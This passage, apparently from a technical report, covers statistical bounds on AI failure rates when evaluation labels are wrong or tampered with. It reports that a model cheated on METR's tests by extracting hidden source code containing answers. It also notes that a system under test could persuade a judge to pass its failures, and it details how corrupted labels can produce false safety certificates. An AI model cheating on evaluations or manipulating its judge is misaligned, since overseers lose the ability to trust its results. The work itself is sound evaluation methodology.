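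With the tests themselves in order, the evaluator still has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

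| Scoring of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The first interval covers only sampling error under one scoring rule, and it excludes the estimates under the other two. A failure rate would have changed less, because relabelling a share of items can change it by at most that share. But this case contradicts the assumption that ε is a fixed property of the labelling process. A scorer that sometimes overlooks cheating makes more errors when the system cheats more often, so a cap on ε that was high enough for an earlier model may be too low for the next one.

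### Measurements that would settle the question

For a given evaluation, the most useful measurement is a blind review of a random sample of the outputs that the labeller passed. The required sample sizes are the same as for a clean run. If reviewers check 299 passes and find no failures, the failure rate among the passes is below 1% with 95% confidence, assuming the reviewers are right. The evaluator should also review a random sample of the flagged outputs, and publish the counts and selection probabilities for both groups. Without the selection probabilities, readers have the same problem as with the 1,050 answers above.

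Testing whether TPR is stable requires many true failures of each kind. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the missed-failure rate from 2% to 12%, an evaluator needs roughly 100 failures in each of the two groups. A system that fails on 0.2% of outputs produces 100 failures in about 50,000 outputs, so in practice she will have to collect failures from other systems or write them herself. The result holds for those failures, and she needs a reason to believe that the system's own failures resemble them. FPR is easier to check because true passes are plentiful in every style and category.

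Two reviewers should label the same random sample of outputs, without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's, to measure the reviewers' own errors. A table counting each combination of their labels shows whether one reviewer is stricter, which the agreement rate alone does not. A third reviewer with more information, such as an expert who can test whether harmful instructions work, should check some of the cases where the first two agree, because comparing their labels cannot reveal errors they share.

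To check whether label errors are independent across items, the evaluator needs to record each item's template, topic, batch and judge version. She can then compare how often two items from the same group are both mislabelled with how often two items from different groups are. She could also relabel a few hundred outputs with a reworded judge prompt to see how much of the recorded failure rate depends on the prompt's wording.

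## When label errors depend on the past or come in batches

A reviewer who has passed fifty outputs in a row may read the next one less carefully. A judge with a faulty prompt may mislabel everything until someone fixes the prompt. If the system under test has a memory, one true failure can make another more likely. In all these cases the labels are no longer independent, which can leave the bounds unaffected or make them up to ten times worse.

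### Errors that react to earlier labels

The per-step cap requires that, given everything recorded so far, the next label's distribution is within ε of the true one. An error may depend on earlier labels, on the bettor's wealth and on the true label of the current item. But the labeller cannot carry unused errors over to later steps, as an adversary with a total budget could.

Suppose the evaluator bets against θ ≥ 2% with ε = 1% and a bet of 0.99, and her wealth stands at 19.9. One more pass would take it past 20. If the system really fails on 2% of outputs, correct labels produce that pass with a probability of 98%. A labeller who wants the certificate can raise this to 99%, but the cap allows no more. A pass multiplies the wealth by 1.0099 and a failure by 0.0199, so the expected factor is

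0.99 × 1.0099 + 0.01 × 0.0199 = 1.

The game is still fair, and the calculation would be the same at any other wealth and after any other history.

Coverage still holds when label errors depend on the past because Wang and Ramdas compare the recorded distribution with the true one label by label. They point out that each observation may therefore come from a different distribution, even one that depends on the past, as long as it lies within ε of the true one. They assume independence in their theorems only to keep the notation simple.

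Saha and Ramdas model the dependence as an adversary who, at every step, looks at all earlier observations and picks any distribution within ε of P0. They prove in Theorem 2.2 that the chance of ever falsely rejecting P0 is still at most α. This holds because the test's normalisation already accounts for the most that any such choice can add to the expected factor.

The simple bound U + ε also still holds. If the true failure rate is θ, each label is "failure" with probability at least θ − ε, whatever came before it. A low count of failure labels is then no more likely than it would be with independent labels at the rate θ − ε, so the 3,000 passes still give a bound of 1.10%.

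### Does the interval stay narrow?

A valid interval can still be too wide to use, and here both papers assume independent data. Wang and Ramdas's guarantee that the width is at most 28σ√ε is one example. Its proof has five steps:

1. For a candidate value m away from the true mean μ, they divide each round's factor by 1 + b(μ − m) + b²(σ² + (μ − m)²)/2 + 1.5ε and show that the result is a supermartingale. The recorded distribution enters only through the same comparison as before, given the past.
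2. The bets are constant, so the product of these divisors is a fixed number. Taking expectations one round at a time then bounds the expected value of the undivided product.
3. Markov's inequality turns this into a probability statement for one sample size and one value of m.
4. They find that m by solving a quadratic equation. Its coefficients contain no data, so m is a fixed number and the previous step applies to it.
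5. Algebra puts m within 14σ√ε of the true mean. The same argument on the other side, and the sum of the two error probabilities, give 28σ√ε.

None of these steps requires independence, so the guarantee extends to errors that obey the per-step cap, provided the true distribution has the same mean and the same limit on its variance at every step. Wang and Ramdas do not state this extension, and it doesn't make the guarantee any more useful for labels.

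Saha and Ramdas prove in Theorem 2.6 that, for independent draws from one distribution near P1, the logarithm of the wealth divided by the number of labels converges to a constant, which measures the speed of their test. They also give a lower bound on that constant. When errors depend on the past, this ratio may not converge, because a labeller can raise false alarms for a thousand labels and then stop for ten thousand.

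The lower bound still holds in this setting, although their paper doesn't prove it. The logarithm of each factor is bounded, so its expected value given the past can fall only as far as their bound already allows. A law of large numbers for dependent data then gives the same lower bound for the long-run average of these logarithms. For pass-or-fail labels, only the share of recorded failures matters. In the earlier test of 3% against 0.5%, a recorded rate that alternates between 0% and 1% leads to rejection after about 450 labels, the same as a steady 0.5%.

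### Errors that arrive in batches

If the 3,000 labels come in 30 batches of 100, and each batch independently has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong, then each label has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that no batch is wrong is 0.99^30, or 74%. In the other 26% of runs, at least 100 labels, or 3.3% of the total, are wrong.

The consequences are worst for someone trying to show that a system is unsafe. Take a system that never fails and a bad batch in which the judge flags everything. Before the first flag, the next label has about a 1% chance of being wrong. After it, the remaining 99 labels in the batch are certain to be wrong, so the per-step cap no longer holds. With a cap of 1%, 44 recorded failures were enough to conclude that θ exceeds 0.1%, and one bad batch produces 100. The evaluator would wrongly call this system unsafe in 26% of runs instead of at most 5%.

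A bad batch in which the judge passes everything does less harm. If θ is 2%, then 99 passes in a batch raise the chance that the batch is bad only from 1% to 7%. The next label's recorded failure rate is then 0.14 percentage points below the true one, well within the cap. Someone who knew that the batch was bad would put the gap at two points. The system's failures are also spread over all 30 batches, so hiding all of them would take many bad batches at once.

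This reassurance no longer holds if true failures cluster too. Suppose that each batch contains 100 variants of one template, that the system fails on every variant of 5% of the templates, and that the labeller misses a whole batch of failures one time in five. The failure rate is then 5%, and 1% of labels are wrong on average. The chance of recording no failures is 0.96^30, or 29%, so the bound of 1.10% is wrong far more often than it should be. Even with perfect labels, the chance would be 21%.

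The evaluator can restore validity by treating each batch average as a single observation. Wang and Ramdas's betting process accepts any data between 0 and 1, and after n observations of zero its upper limit is

(1 + ε)·α^(−1/n) − 1.

For n = 3,000 this is 1.1%, and for n = 30 it is 11.6%. The larger bet 1/(1 − m + ε) lowers the second figure to 10.5%. Wrong labels account for only about one percentage point of that, and the rest comes from having 30 observations instead of 3,000. Smaller batches would therefore lower the limit a lot. With 300 batches of ten, it would be 2.0%.

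The betting proof assumes only that, given the earlier batches, the expected average of the next batch is within ε of θ, which is a weaker condition than a cap on TV distance. The 11.6% limit therefore holds whether whole batches go wrong, single errors are scattered through every batch, or both.

An evaluator who knows that label errors cluster but true failures are independent can get a much tighter bound by scoring each batch by whether it contains any recorded failure. A batch of 100 contains at least one true failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^100. If thirty batches have no recorded failures and at most 1% of batches are bad, the upper bound on this probability is 10.5%, which gives an upper bound of 0.11% on θ. The same method works in Saha and Ramdas's test, because an observation there can be anything, including a whole batch of labels.

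| Assumption about the labels | Bound on θ after 3,000 passes |
|---|---|
| Each label meets the per-step cap of 1% | 1.10% |
| Each batch has at most a 1% chance of containing any wrong label, and true failures are independent | 0.11% |
| At most 1% of a batch's labels are wrong on average, and errors and failures may cluster within it | 11.6% |

The bound of 0.11% relies on the labeller's errors coming only as rare bad batches, so the evaluator needs a good reason to believe that they do. Suppose a system has θ = 1% and the labeller misses every failure. The labeller is wrong about only 1% of outputs but makes at least one mistake in 63% of the batches. The record would contain no failures, and the bound would be about a ninth of the true failure rate.

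### True failures that depend on one another

If an agent remembers its earlier tasks, or developers update a system during the evaluation, there is no single failure rate to bound. Each output has its own probability of failure given the past, and the natural target is the average of these probabilities over the outputs so far. In *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity*, Mineiro and Howard (2023) use the same kind of average for the whole distribution of a numerical outcome. This average changes with each new observation, unless the observations are independent draws from one distribution, in which case it equals that distribution.

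In one of their simulations, two runs of the same random process settle on different averages, and the bounds track each run's own average. Similarly, an evaluator who tests an agent with a memory gets a bound on the failure rate of the run she observed, but another run of the same agent could settle on a higher one.

Under arbitrary dependence, no method can guarantee that bounds on a whole distribution will become narrow. Mineiro and Howard therefore describe their bounds as "Always Valid And Sometimes Trivial". This difficulty doesn't arise with pass-or-fail labels because there is only one number to estimate. That number changes if the system's behaviour changes, but not if the evaluator changes how outputs are chosen.

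In the betting games, the choice of bets determines whether the result applies to the running average. Suppose a system never fails on odd-numbered items and fails on 10% of even-numbered ones, so the average is 5%. Even with perfect labels, a bettor who doubts a rate of 3% and bets only on the odd-numbered items reaches a wealth of 20 after 99 bets. She has correctly refuted the claim that every item has a failure rate of at least 3%, but the average is still 5%. A rejection in Saha and Ramdas's Theorem 4.2 also refutes only a claim about every item, since the theorem lets the true distribution change from step to step as long as each one satisfies the claim under test.

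A constant bet prevents this. Let q_i be the probability, given the past, that label i is "failure". The expected factor for that label is 1 + b(m − ε − q_i). For a given average of the q_i, the product of these expected factors is largest when the q_i are all equal. If the average is at least m − ε, the product is at most 1, and the wealth is no larger than it would be in a fair game. So with constant bets, or an average over several constant bets, the evaluator can bound the running average. Under this argument, which is not in either paper, the gap between the true and recorded rates may also exceed the cap ε at some steps, as long as its average is at most ε when she stops.

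The running average may not be the quantity she wants. In the template example with clean labels, the first variant of each template fails with probability 5%. If it passes, the other 99 are certain to pass. The average over a run with no failures is therefore 0.05%, and the usual bound of 0.10% covers it. But a user who brings a new template still faces a 5% chance of failure.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, set a similar target for deployed models that change over time. In their main example, a hospital retrains a medical assistant every week, and at most 5% of the answers it releases may fail an automatic check. Their method limits the failure rate among released answers at all times simultaneously, up to a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. It requires limits on how fast the model's behaviour drifts.

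In their experiments, CRC, an existing method that sets its threshold once and assumes the order of the data is irrelevant, exceeded the limit in none of 480 replays of benchmark data, but in 36 of 160 replays with hostile orderings. Khosravi and Huo's method never exceeded it, though it released nothing in 9 of the 16 hostile settings. All these results assume the automatic check is always right, and the paper leaves imperfect checks and language-model judges as an open problem. Adding ε would not be enough to account for an imperfect check, because if the check is wrong on 1% of all outputs and the system releases half of them, as many as 2% of the released outputs could have wrong verdicts.

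### Wrong feedback in online conformal prediction

Online conformal prediction avoids assumptions about dependence in another way. A model gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and a higher threshold makes the set larger. If the target is to miss the right answer 10% of the time, the threshold rises by 0.9 of a step after each miss and falls by 0.1 of a step after each hit, so it settles only where one set in ten misses. The guarantee covers the share of misses in the actual sequence, so it holds even for dependent data or data chosen by an adversary. However, it assumes correct feedback about which sets missed.

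Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse what happens when some of this feedback is flipped. For arbitrary flips, they bound the gap between the actual and target miss rates by the sum of three terms:

- a start-up term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows;
- the difference between the number of false misses and the number of hidden misses, divided by the number of rounds;
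- a term for the drift that occurs when wrong feedback pushes the threshold outside the range of possible scores.

They remove the drift by ignoring feedback whenever the threshold is out of range, because the set then contains either every answer or none, so the right feedback is obvious. The second term remains, and more data does not reduce it. It has the same form as the gap between q and θ, where false alarms and missed failures also cancel.

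If feedback flips independently with probability p, their bound on the long-run gap is 2p for the standard method and p with this filter. They can also remove the gap. In some rounds they use a full or an empty set, for which they know the right feedback, and this lets them estimate p. They then subtract the expected effect of the flips, much as Rogan and Gladen do for a judge. The correction requires p to be below 50% and a training phase that grows with the number of rounds.

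They also consider arbitrary flips that tend to persist. They divide time into frames of length Δ and assume that, within each frame, the feedback switches from its first-round state (right or wrong) in at most f rounds. Checking the first round of each frame and assuming that nothing changes keeps the long-run gap below f/Δ. Their bounds for the other two methods are too loose for a useful comparison, because each contains the larger of f and Δ − f, which is at least Δ/2. The bound is therefore never below 100% for the standard method or 50% for the filter.

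None of this bounds θ, because the method adjusts the threshold that sets its prediction sets, and an evaluator has no such threshold. But she can check each batch, as the method checks each frame. If she secretly adds one known failure and one known pass to every batch of 100, she will detect any batch in which the labeller passes everything or flags everything. For 30 batches, this requires 60 extra labels. The check offers little protection if the labeller's errors change within a batch.

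### When shuffling the items helps

Shuffling helps when label errors depend on the kind of item and the items would otherwise arrive grouped by kind. Suppose 5% of the outputs are about chemistry, the system fails on 20% of these, and the judge misses every such failure. If the items are drawn in random order, each label has a 1% chance of being a missed failure, and a cap of 1% holds at every step. If the evaluator works through the topics one by one, the gap is zero on most topics and 20 percentage points on chemistry. She might also stop before reaching the chemistry outputs.

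Shuffling before labelling also keeps a cluster of failures from falling within one bad labelling session. If the variants of one template are spread over 30 sessions, a single bad session can hide only about a thirtieth of that template's failures. Shuffling does not prevent the session's errors, however, and 100 false alarms among 3,000 labels inflate the failure count equally in any order. Shuffling existing labels does not change the bound U + ε, because the Clopper–Pearson calculation uses only the count.

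Shuffling also doesn't add variety. A sample with 100 variants of each of 30 templates still covers only 30 templates, and if the system fails on 5% of templates, there is a 21% chance that the sample contains none of the templates it fails on. For an agent with a memory, changing the order of tasks can also change the failure rate.

Clustering in the judge's errors does not affect the bound of 0.99% from the 300 random expert reviews. If the outputs themselves are clustered, though, that bound may hold for the 3,000 outputs but not for new ones.

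### How to justify the per-step cap

A per-step cap on the error rate has to hold given everything the evaluator uses to choose her bets and decide when to stop, so an average error rate of 1% does not establish a per-step cap of 1%. If she looks only at earlier labels, the cap has to hold after every possible sequence of labels. If she also considers who is reviewing the next output, it has to hold for every reviewer too, including the least accurate.

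Constant bets make this easier because the cap can apply to the average error rate instead of the rate at each step. Suppose reviewers mislabel 0.5% of outputs in nine sessions out of ten and 5% in the tenth, when they are tired, and the evaluator knows which session is which. A per-step cap would have to be 5%, but the average is only 0.95%, so with constant bets and sessions of equal size, a cap of 1% is enough at the end of all ten. The evaluator still needs evidence that reviewers are tired in no more than one session in ten.

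Data can rule out strong dependence between label errors, but not weak dependence. To show that fewer than 1% of the labels that follow an error are wrong, an evaluator would need 299 such labels, all correct. At an error rate of 1%, she would have to review about 30,000 labels to find that many errors. She can detect a wholly bad batch far more easily, by having the ten labels on either side of each wrong label a reviewer finds checked too.

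Most of the justification therefore has to come from how the labelling is organised. The evaluator should draw the items at random, fix the judge's version and prompt in advance, and have it label each output separately, without seeing earlier outputs or verdicts. With human reviewers, she should assign outputs at random and not show them the running count. If she still cannot rule out bad sessions, she can use many short sessions and treat each session's average as one observation.

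## When an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt

The per-step cap does not let a labeller save up errors and make them all at once, but someone who wants a particular verdict has no reason to respect that limit. A person with write access to the finished record could change 30 labels out of 3,000, choosing the changes that shift the result most. The harm depends on what the person can see and on whether the limit applies to each label or only to the total.

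### What the adversary sees

In statistics, an adversary is whoever corrupts the data in the worst possible way. In a safety evaluation, this could be a developer who controls the labelling and has a launch date to meet, or a reviewer who colludes with that developer. It could also be the system under test, if it adds text to its failures that persuades the judge to pass them. Khosravi and Huo consider fake accounts, colluding annotators and leaked test items in their work on leaderboards. They cite simulations in which 381 rigged votes moved a low-ranked model up four places on Chatbot Arena, whose public file holds nearly two million votes.

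An adversary who wants the system to pass hides failures and does nothing else. A false alarm would use up one of the permitted changes and raise the very count that the adversary wants to lower. (A competitor who wants the system to fail would do the reverse.)

Suppose the adversary may change 30 of the 3,000 labels and wants a record without failures. An adversary who sees nothing has to pick 30 positions in advance and write "pass" in each. If the system fails on 1% of outputs, this hides 0.3 failures on average. The other 2,970 labels are correct, so a record without failures still supports a 95% bound of 0.101%, as in Huber's model.

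If the outputs are independent, seeing the earlier labels doesn't help the adversary guess where the failures are, because the next output is just as likely to be a failure whatever came before.

Seeing the current true label helps the adversary a great deal, because it can use its changes only on failures, relabeling each as a pass. The record then shows no failures until the 31st occurs. Seeing the whole sample in advance doesn't make a clean record any more likely, since either way the record is clean exactly when the sample contains at most 30 failures. But it does let the adversary leave the labels alone when there are too many failures to hide, such as 60, and so avoid the risk of discovery.

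So most of the damage an adversary can do comes from knowing which outputs are failures, and any labeller has to know that to do the job.

### Thirty changed labels in three thousand

Under replacement corruption, the adversary sees the whole sample and changes up to a share ε of it. Wang and Ramdas call an interval replacement-robust if, with probability at least 1 − α, it contains the true value for every such change at once. The guarantee must cover all changes at once because the adversary looks at the data before choosing one. Learning theorists call this nasty noise, or nasty classification noise if only the labels can change, a term that *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) also uses.

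For pass-or-fail labels such a bound is easy to compute. If the record shows x failures and at most C labels are wrong, the sample contained at most x + C true failures. The Clopper–Pearson bound rises with the count, so its value for x + C failures is at least as high as the bound that the true labels would have given, and that one covers θ with a probability of 95%. For the clean run, x is 0 and C is 30. Solving

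P(at most 30 failures in 3,000 items, each failing with probability p) = 0.05

gives p = 1.35%. No lower bound would do, because for any smaller failure rate the adversary can produce a clean record more than 5% of the time.

The 1.10% bound for TV contamination is therefore not valid here. A system with a failure rate just above 1.10% produces 30 or fewer failures in about 34% of samples, and the adversary can relabel every failure in those samples as a pass. The bound would then be wrong about 34% of the time instead of 5%.

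The difference comes from chance variation in the number of failures in the sample. Suppose that θ is 1.3%, so the expected number of failures is 39. Under independent TV contamination with a cap of 1%, the recorded failure rate is at least 0.3%, and the chance of a clean record, with no failures, is at most about one in 8,000. An adversary who can change 30 labels can produce a clean record whenever the sample contains 30 or fewer failures, which happens about 8% of the time.

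This advantage shrinks as the sample grows, because the number of changes grows in proportion to n but the typical fluctuation in the number of failures grows only in proportion to √n. As a share of the sample, the fluctuation that the adversary can exploit is about 1.645·√(ε(1−ε)/n), which falls by a factor of ten when the sample becomes 100 times larger.

| Items, none recorded as a failure | Labels the adversary may change | Bound under independent TV contamination | Bound under replacement |
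|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 1.10% | 1.35% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 1.01% | 1.10% |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | 1.001% | 1.03% |

Both columns approach 1%, so the width floor is the same in both models.

An evaluator may face accidental errors as well as tampering. If each label has up to a 1% chance of being wrong by accident and someone then changes up to 30 of them, the evaluator adds the two allowances, and the bound for the clean run is 2.35%.

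### How replacement relates to TV contamination

The bound for an adversary who sees everything doesn't quite hold against TV contamination, because the number of wrong labels is then random. With ε = 1%, a labeller who misses every failure of a system that fails 1% of the time stays within the cap, even if the sample happens to contain 45 failures, which is more than 30 label changes could hide.

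Replacement is therefore the milder model for showing that a system is unsafe. If at most 30 of the 3,000 labels are wrong, 37 recorded failures are enough to conclude that θ exceeds 0.1%, because at least seven of them must be real. Under TV contamination, the same conclusion required 44 recorded failures, because the labeller might have produced more than 30 false alarms by chance.

Wang and Ramdas's Lemma 4 connects the two models by doubling the budget. Suppose that an interval covers the true value with probability 1 − α when an adversary may replace up to a share 2ε of t observations. The lemma states that it then also covers under TV contamination of ε, with probability at least

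1 − α − e^(−2tε²).

In the proof, each true observation is drawn together with its recorded version so that the two differ with probability at most ε, which is always possible when their distributions are within TV distance ε. On average, at most εt of the pairs differ. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value, then implies that more than 2εt differ with probability at most e^(−2tε²). Otherwise, the recorded sample is the true one with at most 2εt replacements, which the interval can tolerate.

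For 3,000 labels and ε = 1%, the last term is e^(−0.6), or 0.55, and the lemma guarantees only 40% coverage. The actual chance of more than 60 differences is below one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality greatly overstates this chance because it ignores how rare the differences are, and at this ε it takes about 23,000 labels to bring the term down to 1%. Even with the exact probability, allowing for 60 hidden failures gives a bound of about 2.5% for the clean run, while U + ε gives 1.10% directly.

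Wang and Ramdas need Lemma 4 to compare their confidence sequence with a guarantee that Lugosi and Mendelson proved in 2021 for a trimmed mean under replacement. A trimmed mean limits the influence of the most extreme observations at both ends. The guarantee gives an interval at least 96σ√ε wide, or about 136σ√ε once Lemma 4 has doubled the budget. Wang and Ramdas's interval is at most 28σ√ε wide. The trimmed mean also breaks down when ε reaches 1/16, while Wang and Ramdas's interval stays finite up to 8/13.

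The comparison is a little unfair to Lugosi and Mendelson, who wanted an estimate whose error shrinks at the right rate and did not try to make the constants small, as Wang and Ramdas acknowledge. Their estimate also withstands an adversary who has seen the data. Still, neither width is useful for labels. With ε = 1%, α = 5% and 3,000 labels, Lugosi and Mendelson's theorem requires trimming about 11.5% at each end. If fewer than 11.5% of the labels are "failure", trimming removes the effect of all of them and the estimate is zero. Methods of this kind limit the influence of rare extreme values, which in a safety evaluation are the failures the evaluator is looking for.

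### Spending the whole budget early

Wang and Ramdas deliberately do not define a sequential version of replacement. In their view, the adversary works offline, after all the data exist, whereas a sequential evaluator draws conclusions while data are still arriving. This is true in many cases, but an evaluator can also take a file of labels that someone has already edited, read them one at a time, and stop when she is satisfied.

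Suppose that she plans for up to 3,000 labels, θ is 5%, and the adversary may change 30 labels. She bets against θ ≥ 2% with a cap of 1%, and a run of 305 passes brings her wealth to 20. The first 305 outputs contain about 15 failures on average and almost never more than 30, so the adversary can hide them all, usually with about half of the allowed changes. She then stops and wrongly certifies that the failure rate is below 2%. This happens more than 99.9% of the time, when it should happen at most 5% of the time.

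The changes amount to about 0.5% of the planned labels but 5% of the labels she used. If she had labelled all 3,000, about 120 failures would still have been recorded whatever the adversary did, and she would not have issued a certificate.

Her guarantee fails because the adversary exceeds the per-step cap. During the burst, the next label is certain to be a pass, although the output has a 5% chance of failing, so the gap is five percentage points. She could raise ε to 5%, but then she could never certify a failure rate below 5%. The problem is worse for leaderboards, because a vote that is certain to favour one model is 50 percentage points away from an even contest. A per-step cap that allows forged votes must therefore be at least 50%, and Khosravi and Huo prove that no test can then extract any information from the votes.

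The repair is to count wrong labels instead of capping their probability. Let C_t be the largest number of wrong labels there can be among the first t. The recorded share of failures then differs from the true share by at most C_t/t, at every t. Take a confidence sequence for clean labels of the form "share of failures ± w_t", where the margin w_t depends only on t. With a probability of 95%, θ lies within w_t of the true share at every t, and so it lies within

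w_t + C_t/t

of the recorded share at every t. The step from the true share to the recorded one is plain arithmetic and involves no probability, so it holds whether the adversary has seen the past, the present or the future. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a similar repair for bandit problems, in which an algorithm learns by trial which choices pay best. The radius of its confidence sequence includes an extra term proportional to the total corruption.

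A confidence sequence whose margin doesn't depend on the data is wide when failures are rare, as with the earlier margin of 3.2 points. Constant bets give a narrower one, and they make it easy to allow for corrupted labels. The bettor's wealth depends only on the numbers of passes and failures she has seen, so she can compute it with C_t of the recorded passes counted as failures. For the 3,000 passes, with C_t = 30 and a bet of 0.34, the upper limit is 1.51%, compared with 1.35% for an evaluator who looks at the data only once. In the game against 2%, a bet of 0.35 now needs 2,267 passes instead of the earlier 305, and the early burst no longer works.

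Whether the confidence interval's width has a floor depends on how the adversary's budget grows. If the budget stays at 30 changed labels however long the evaluation lasts, C_t/t falls from 1 percentage point after 3,000 labels to 0.1 points after 30,000, and eventually approaches zero. If the adversary can always change 1% of the labels so far, C_t/t stays at 1 point. A budget based on the planned total is the dangerous case for early stopping, because the adversary can make all the changes early. For example, 30 changes in the first 305 labels amount to 9.8 points.

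Often the evaluator has no idea what C_t is. Khosravi and Huo's answer is to publish the number of corrupted records that a conclusion can withstand, and to leave readers to judge whether there could have been more. Applied to the 3,000 passes and a bet of 0.3 against θ ≥ 2%, their calculation runs as follows:

1. The passes bring the logarithm of the wealth to 3,000 × log(1.006), or 17.9.
2. Rejection requires log 20, or 3.0, which leaves 14.95 to spare.
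3. A hidden failure multiplies the wealth by 1.006 when it should have multiplied it by 0.706, so it adds log(1.006/0.706), or 0.354.
4. Dividing 14.95 by 0.354 gives 42.2.

The evaluator can therefore state that the failure rate is below 2% unless more than 42 labels are wrong. If the sample size had been fixed in advance, the Clopper–Pearson calculation would have supported the same claim with up to 47 wrong labels.

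Khosravi and Huo distinguish forged votes from genuine votes that an attacker changes after seeing them. In their leaderboard setting, a changed vote can add about twice as much false evidence as a forged one, and a certificate designed only for forgeries fails against an attacker who changes votes. The difference is far greater when failures are rare. Blindly inserting an extra pass adds only log(1.006), or about 0.006, to the logarithm of the wealth, while changing a known failure into a pass adds 59 times as much. An evaluator who assumed the leaderboard's factor of two would therefore badly underestimate how much false evidence a labeller who can recognize failures could add.

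### Theory on whether seeing the sample helps

In the clean run, an adversary who could change 30 labels did somewhat more damage than independent errors at the same rate. To find out whether this is true in general, theorists compare an adaptive adversary, who sees the sample, with an oblivious one, who has to commit to a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. The word "oblivious" is slightly misleading, because in the version that matches TV contamination the adversary can still fix a rule such as "pass every failure", so the errors can depend on the true label.

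In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022), a method withstands oblivious adversaries if it succeeds with high probability for each corrupted distribution, whereas to withstand adaptive ones it must, with high probability, draw a sample on which it succeeds for every corruption. The paper proves that these two requirements are nearly the same for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. A failure rate is an average, so the result covers it without any change to the method.

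Some calculations on labels are much more vulnerable to an adaptive adversary than to an oblivious one. One example is a program that tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is divisible by 100. An oblivious adversary can hardly affect the outcome, but an adaptive one can count the heads and change a few tosses to get either answer. A certificate with a sharp cut-off has a mild form of this weakness, because when the recorded count is just over the limit, an adversary who knows the count can reverse the result by changing only a label or two.

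Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that the equivalence extends to all algorithms and all reasonable kinds of corruption if the evaluator collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. Blanc and Valiant (2026) prove this in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. They show that, after the random selection, an adaptive adversary is almost equivalent to an oblivious one who picks a strategy at random. If a random mixture of strategies can fool a method, at least one strategy in the mixture fools it just as often, so a method that withstands every oblivious strategy is also safe against an adaptive adversary.

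The theorem requires a sample of the order of n⁴(log d)²/δ⁴, where n is the number of observations that the method uses, d is the number of values that the adversary can give to an observation, and δ is the permitted difference in behaviour. Even for pass-or-fail labels, where d is only 2, n⁴ is about 80 trillion for 3,000 labels. Collecting such a sample isn't worthwhile for a single failure rate, because the evaluator can keep all 3,000 labels and accept a bound of 1.35% instead of 1.10%. The theorem is more useful for complicated methods whose behaviour under tampering nobody knows how to calculate.

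Some problems do require much more data when the adversary sees the sample. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) study how to test whether Gaussian data in d dimensions has mean zero or a mean at least a distance r from zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they find that an adaptive adversary raises the required sample size to the larger of √d/r² and dε²/r⁴. Against an oblivious adversary, the term that dominates in very high dimensions is dε³/r⁴, which is smaller by a factor of ε, or roughly a hundredfold at ε = 1%. They also give evidence that the gap disappears for methods that run in a reasonable time.

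The separation does not arise for a single failure rate. In one dimension, with ε smaller than r as the problem requires, both formulas reduce to 1/r². Canonne and colleagues also note that there is no separation, even in high dimensions, for estimating a mean rather than testing whether it is zero. Testing thousands of failure rates jointly, to learn whether any of them had moved, would be closer to their problem, but the result would not carry over directly because labels are not Gaussian.

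In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) study the problem closest to certification, which is choosing between two known distributions, such as failure rates of 3% and 0.5%. They show that an adaptive adversary with budget ε makes the problem no harder, up to a constant factor in the sample size, than an oblivious one with a slightly larger budget. The clean run shows the same pattern, with replacement at 1% giving the same bound as TV contamination at 1.25% for 3,000 labels, 1.09% for 30,000 and 1.03% for 300,000.

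They also prove that Huber contamination with a budget of 2ε is about as hard as TV contamination with a budget of ε. This is consistent with the bounds of 0.10% and 1.10% for the clean run, because their test, like Saha and Ramdas's, must also pass a good system despite false alarms. For an evaluator who only wants to avoid false certificates, the two models still give very different bounds.

They also show that a tiny misjudgement of ε can greatly increase the number of observations needed, or make a test fail completely. Their example has three possible outcomes. With only two labels, the increase is modest as long as ε is at most a quarter of the difference between the two failure rates. Wrong labels can then at most halve that difference, so the test needs at most about four times as many labels. This limit does not apply to graded scores from a judge.

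*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two adversaries who corrupt the data used to train classifiers. A malicious adversary can corrupt only a random subset of the examples, while a nasty one chooses the subset after seeing them all. The paper proves that if a class of functions can be learned efficiently under malicious noise for any distribution of inputs, it can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error that is higher by about that rate. When the distribution is fixed and known, the paper shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for some classes the rate of malicious noise that efficient algorithms can tolerate is arbitrarily many times the rate of nasty noise they can tolerate.

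That separation is about what a computer can do in a reasonable time, so it is irrelevant to counting failures. The equivalence doesn't help much either, because one extra percentage point of error may be acceptable in a classifier but is ten times the threshold in a certificate at 0.1%. With 1% noise on labels, a malicious adversary hides 1% of the failures and a nasty one can hide all 30, which is again the difference between 0.10% and 1.35%.

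### Finding out which adversary an evaluation faces

We cannot tell from the labels alone whether an adversary chose which ones to corrupt, so we need evidence of who could see and change what, and when. An access log shows whether anyone could edit labels after the run. If the evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of each batch before the next one begins, later changes can be detected, and suspicion is limited to the people and programs that produced the labels.

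Assigning outputs to reviewers at random limits what a corrupt reviewer can do. Suppose 30 reviewers label 100 outputs each and at most one reviewer is corrupt. The other 2,900 labels come from honest reviewers and cover a random sample of the outputs, so if no failures are recorded, the bound is 0.103%, even though the evaluator doesn't know which reviewer is corrupt. This assumes that the adversary chose the reviewer before the outputs were assigned. If the adversary can see which reviewer received the failures before deciding whom to bribe, the bound rises to 0.22%.

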